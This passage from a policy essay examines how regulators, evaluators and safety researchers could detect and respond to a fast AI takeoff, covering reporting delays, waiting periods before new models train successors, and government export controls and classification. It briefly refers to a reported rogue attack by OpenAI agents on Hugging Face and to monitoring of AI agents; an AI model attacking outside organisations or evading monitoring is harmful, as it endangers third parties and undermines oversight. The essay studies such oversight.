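Outsiders usually lose the most time waiting for evidence. OpenAI had the investigators' first report by day 25, but the investigators published nothing until day 46. A rule that regulators receive such reports at the same time as the company would have given officials at least three extra weeks. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, and a law could require them to report to a named official within a day or two, before anyone has decided what the public may read.

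Officials would still have to decide what to do with an incomplete account. After the first visit, the investigators had seen fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. That may be enough to justify asking a company to pause for a week, but perhaps not closing its data centers.

### Public disclosure

Telling the public takes longest, because the developer usually wants to check the text first. The Hugging Face report came out ten days after the investigators' last visit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, though it apparently removed little that mattered to the conclusions beyond anything noted in the report.

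The monitoring pilot took much longer. METR and Redwood published their account on October 22, 72 days after the work ended and 93 days after it began, so even a three-month window would have closed by then. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

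Public reports can still change what companies do. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown, and he linked to METR's account of how the agents behaved. His essay appeared 17 days after that account and 63 days after the attack. He would have known about the attack anyway, so METR's account was not solely responsible for his call. But without the investigators, the public would have had to rely mainly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face published. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, left some matters undisclosed.

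In a takeoff of six weeks or less, a public report would probably come too late unless its authors had agreed beforehand on what they could publish immediately. A short statement that a company's unreleased model now does nearly all of the company's research would reveal few technical secrets, and the company could approve the wording in advance.

### A waiting period for new models

All these routes would become more useful if a new model could not immediately start designing its successor. On November 30, Amodei proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a significantly more capable frontier model can contribute to research on future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

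If a takeoff begins only when the new model starts work on its successor, the timing condition becomes

detection + access + analysis + decision < waiting period + takeoff window

with the delays now counted from the day the company finishes training the model. The table shows what this does to a two-week window. The figures for Hugging Face are the real ones up to publication, without any time for a decision. The others come from the earlier hypothetical timetables.

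| | Days needed | No wait (14 days in all) | 14-day wait (28) | 60-day wait (74) | 90-day wait (104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | 22 | 8 days late | 6 to spare | 52 to spare | 82 to spare |
| Government institute, told of the model within two weeks | 25 | 11 days late | 3 to spare | 49 to spare | 79 to spare |
| Hugging Face investigation | 46 | 32 days late | 18 days late | 28 to spare | 58 to spare |
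| Government institute, not told for 45 days | 56 | 42 days late | 28 days late | 18 to spare | 48 to spare |
| Ordinary outsider | 103 | 89 days late | 75 days late | 29 days late | 1 to spare |

Anthropic's 14 days would be just enough for an evaluator already inside, or for an institute that hears about the model quickly. The longer period Amodei recommends would leave time for an investigation like the one at OpenAI.

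But a waiting period helps only people who know it has begun. If an outsider notices a new model only because the company's research suddenly speeds up, his 103 days start when the wait ends, so he gains nothing from the wait. To prevent this, the company would have to tell regulators and evaluators on the day it finished training.

The rule could also slow the takeoff itself. If getting from human-level research to far greater capability took five generations of models, waits of 60 days would add up to 300 days, and Anthropic's waits would add up to 70. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during the waits. A company could also avoid the waits by presenting each new model as an improvement too small to require one.

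Anthropic's trial has an exemption as well. Once the company has cleared a new model for internal use, it may use the model for security, alignment and safety work straight away. This could give safety researchers a valuable two-week head start with the best model available. But some safety work also speeds up capabilities research, so somebody has to decide which projects qualify. At Anthropic, METR's team could check those decisions.

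Critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A voluntary wait also doesn't stop rivals that ignore it, and a company that waited alone for 90 days at every generation would soon lose a three-month lead. Amodei accepts that voluntary commitments are not enough and wants a law that binds every frontier developer.

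## What government control or secrecy would do to safety researchers inside

A government that can bind every frontier developer can also decide which of their employees may use a new model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not explain the danger in detail.

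Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). If a 14-day takeoff window had begun on June 12, a foreign safety researcher at the company would have been barred from the model throughout.

### Four arrangements

*Nationalization* means a government takes ownership or direct control of frontier AI development. Governments can also take much smaller steps, such as overseeing private developers, giving them compulsory orders and contracts, or classifying some of their research. *Security classification* legally restricts information to people who have a government clearance and need it for their work.

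| | Who decides whether she keeps access | To whom she can object | Who controls what she says outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight of private developers** | The company | Managers, and the regulator | The company, within whistleblower law |
| **Compulsory orders and contracts** | The company, within the government's terms | Managers, who may have no power to change the terms | The company, and the government for controlled technology |
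| **Classified research in a company** | The government clears her, and the project's managers decide what she needs to see | Managers, or officials with clearance | The government |
| **Single state-run project** | The government | The project's director, or officials with clearance | The government |

A researcher who loses her job at a private developer can join a rival, but if a single state-run project turned her away, she would have no other frontier developer to join.

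### Compulsory orders

The June order used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. American law also treats showing such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). The usual rules exempt permanent residents. The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company is unlikely to keep a foreign employee on a project while its lawyers argue about the order.

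Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities, so it shut off both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards and offered officials more early access to models that could affect national security, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Officials can therefore use such an order to bargain with a developer.

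The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The Biden administration used it in a milder way, to make AI developers report their safety test results, as Boak (2024) describes in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. If an order required a developer to give military work priority on its chips, the safety team could lose computing power even if no one had decided to weaken it.

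### How classification would work

The president can't simply declare a company's research secret. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials could bring AI research under the order through a contract. Congress could also pass a law like the one that treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone works them out.

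If the government classified the work, a safety researcher would need a security clearance, and her employer or an agency would have to sponsor her. She would list her past jobs, addresses, debts and foreign contacts, investigators would check them, and an official would decide whether to trust her. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. An interim clearance can come within weeks, but agencies don't have to grant one. Judges rarely overturn a refusal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the executive branch decides who gets a clearance.

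Only American citizens can get a full security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare skills access to some secrets, but not to top-secret ones.

Even a researcher with a security clearance may see a document only if the people in charge of it agree that she needs it for her job. Under this *need-to-know* rule, managers could exclude a troublesome researcher by giving her a narrower task, without having to show that she was untrustworthy. The rule is also poorly suited to safety work, because someone looking for hidden faults often can't say in advance which records will contain them.

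A safety researcher would also sign a secrecy agreement. Staff in the most sensitive intelligence programs agree to let the government review, for the rest of their lives, what they write about their work before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without this review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed secrets. Someone who reveals defense secrets can face ten years in prison for each offense, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

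A researcher on a classified project therefore couldn't warn METR or a journalist, as an ordinary insider might. If she worked for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, she could take an urgent concern to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If both took the full time, Congress would hear about the danger on day 21, a week after a two-week window had closed but with three weeks left to act in a six-week takeoff.

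### How many of 100 researchers would keep access

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, found that 37% of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Some have since become citizens, so these figures overstate the share of foreign nationals.

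Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, of whom 40 are foreign nationals, 15 of them permanent residents. Six of the 60 citizens already have a suitable clearance. If the government classifies the work, the number with access after a month is

citizens × share cleared in time × share who need to know

The table assumes that no foreigner gets special permission to see classified work.

| What the government does | Calculation | Researchers with access |
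|---|---|---|
| Lets all current staff continue while it checks them | 100 | 100 |
| Bars foreigners except permanent residents | 60 + 15 | 75 |
| Bars all foreigners | 60 | 60 |
| Classifies the work and quickly clears two thirds of citizens | 60 × ⅔ | 40 |
| Does the same, but managers decide that only half need to know | 60 × ⅔ × ½ | 20 |
| Accepts only existing clearances, and only half need to know | 60 × ⅒ × ½ | 3 |

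The most plausible number under classification is perhaps 20 to 40, but this depends most on how willing officials are to make exceptions. They might decide that losing 60 experts in the middle of a takeoff is too risky.

A developer can prepare by getting security clearances for its safety staff. Some companies presumably have a few cleared employees already. Anthropic said it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had approved models and services from eight other companies for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But the employees who serve government customers may not know how to test a new model for hidden goals.

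### Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to go well beyond classification. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), which he wrote after OpenAI fired him, he predicts some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the government could do this without seizing the companies, through a joint venture or a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with its main weapons suppliers. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

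His main reason is security. He doubts that a startup can stop the Chinese government from stealing a superintelligence, and he thinks a project that keeps its secrets safe could use some of its lead to work on alignment. He also doesn't want private chief executives to command something so powerful, and thinks the government's chain of command is better tested.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to the plan because they think China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed and would probably sabotage the project. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis question the forecast. They expect the government to combine many partial controls, which would let it direct companies without owning them.

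In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought lean against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power in a project whose leaders had no domestic rivals to watch and restrain them. They think a merger could end the race between American companies but intensify the one with China. A single project could have better security, though it might also attract more determined attacks.

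One reply is that several companies can restrain one another only if none of them gets far ahead, and a fast takeoff could give one of them such a lead anyway. That company's leaders would then answer to shareholders instead of voters. An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a single international project and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. This plan would avoid a race with China only if China joined the project or obeyed the ban.

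### When a merger would help insiders

If the government merged the developers, safety researchers would no longer have to guess which company will lead. In the earlier example, the best split of 100 researchers among three developers gave an expected benefit of 6.2. If the government merged all three and kept every researcher, all 100 would work at the leading project, and the benefit would be √100, or 10.

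If the project kept only 20 of the 100 safety researchers, the benefit would be √20, or about 4.5. By this measure, the merger helps only if at least 39 keep access. Quickly clearing 40 would be barely better than leaving the companies separate, and admitting three would be far worse.

The calculation assumes that a government director would listen to the researchers as much as a company's managers would. A director under orders to beat China might listen less. But he would have no product to sell, so he might value their advice more than a chief executive would.

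### What happened to scientists in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a state-run AI project. Several of its scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb, or left because they objected to it.

James Franck had joined the Manhattan Project on condition that he could put his views to a senior official if the United States was about to get the bomb first. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists in Chicago who knew the bomb would probably work. The Franck Report predicted a nuclear arms race if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, and proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island instead. Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer,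 then concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Franck's condition had got him a limited hearing, but the policy didn't change.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to study the bomb in 1939, did not know when or where it would be used. On July 17, 1945, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, held it for about a week. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, 15 days after it was signed and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was abroad and had not seen it when the bomb was dropped. Oppenheimer had also discouraged the petition's circulation at Los Alamos, the laboratory he directed.

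Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. He learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its effort, and he left that December. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not influence them. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

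Oppenheimer had more influence than any of them but later lost it. In 1949 he advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing, the commission voted 4–1 in June 1954 against restoring it. He lost access at the start of this six-month process, so in a fast takeoff even a successful appeal would have come too late. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

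These scientists had access but no power over the decision, and secrecy kept them from seeking allies outside. Most of them, though, were arguing about how to use a weapon that worked. Safety researchers in an AI project would also be trying to find out whether the AI obeyed its operators, and even a director who cared only about winning would need to know that.

A story Richard Feynman told about the Manhattan Project is a better comparison. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for, and stored it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army did not want to tell them more. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. The army gave way because the project could not have continued safely without what Feynman knew, and the plant's engineers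 changed their design.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in other ways too. An AI in internal use might act on its own, whereas the bomb had to be dropped. The project was also secret from the start and took place in wartime, while today's AI developers are famous and their employees can quit. Atomic scientists had their greatest political success after the war, when they lobbied Congress and helped put nuclear research under civilian control in 1946. A fast takeoff might not give AI safety researchers a similar chance afterward.

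### The US government's position in December 2026

The US government does not own or run a frontier developer. In June, Trump suggested making the public a partner in AI companies, which overlaps with Senator Bernie Sanders's call for partial public ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government's actions during the year look much more like Cheng and Katzke's partial controls.

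The longest dispute is over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government did so in March under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a California court struck down one of the designations as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

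A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on September 25. The majority pointed to limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude, and accepted the Pentagon's worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it.

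The designation keeps Claude out of defense work and gives the government no say over whom Anthropic employs, but it could still affect safety researchers. If a developer can be designated a security risk for teaching its model to refuse certain tasks, a company that depends on military contracts may tell its staff not to train models that way.

The government has also gained more influence over releases. An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review of new models but no power to block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House denied that it approves releases. By October it had an unpublished framework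 for evaluating models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. It was unclear whether companies covered by the framework could still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models.

The White House accord of September 29 calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It will also recommend ways to respond to incidents under existing laws, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will not act as an AI research laboratory,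 according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it is not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

One of its leaders, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* It objects that no published rule defines cooperation. Foreign researchers at every American developer therefore have reason to expect they could lose access to a model overnight.

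Officials also pressed Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, to change its management. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after admitting an affair with a woman US officials suspected was a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Pentagon leaders had reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage. The law doesn't let a president appoint a chief executive, but he could use it to make Nvidia produce more for the military and earn less, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. An unnamed Pentagon official denied the discussions took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. If a president can get a chief executive reinstated by lobbying the board, he may be able to get a safety team removed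 or protected in the same way.

Trump said on November 20 that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He also threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad. If those data centers were built in the United States, the government could more easily control the models that run in them.

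Congress may add public rules to these improvised ones. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. The bill would leave the companies in private hands and give their safety researchers auditors they could talk to without needing a security clearance.
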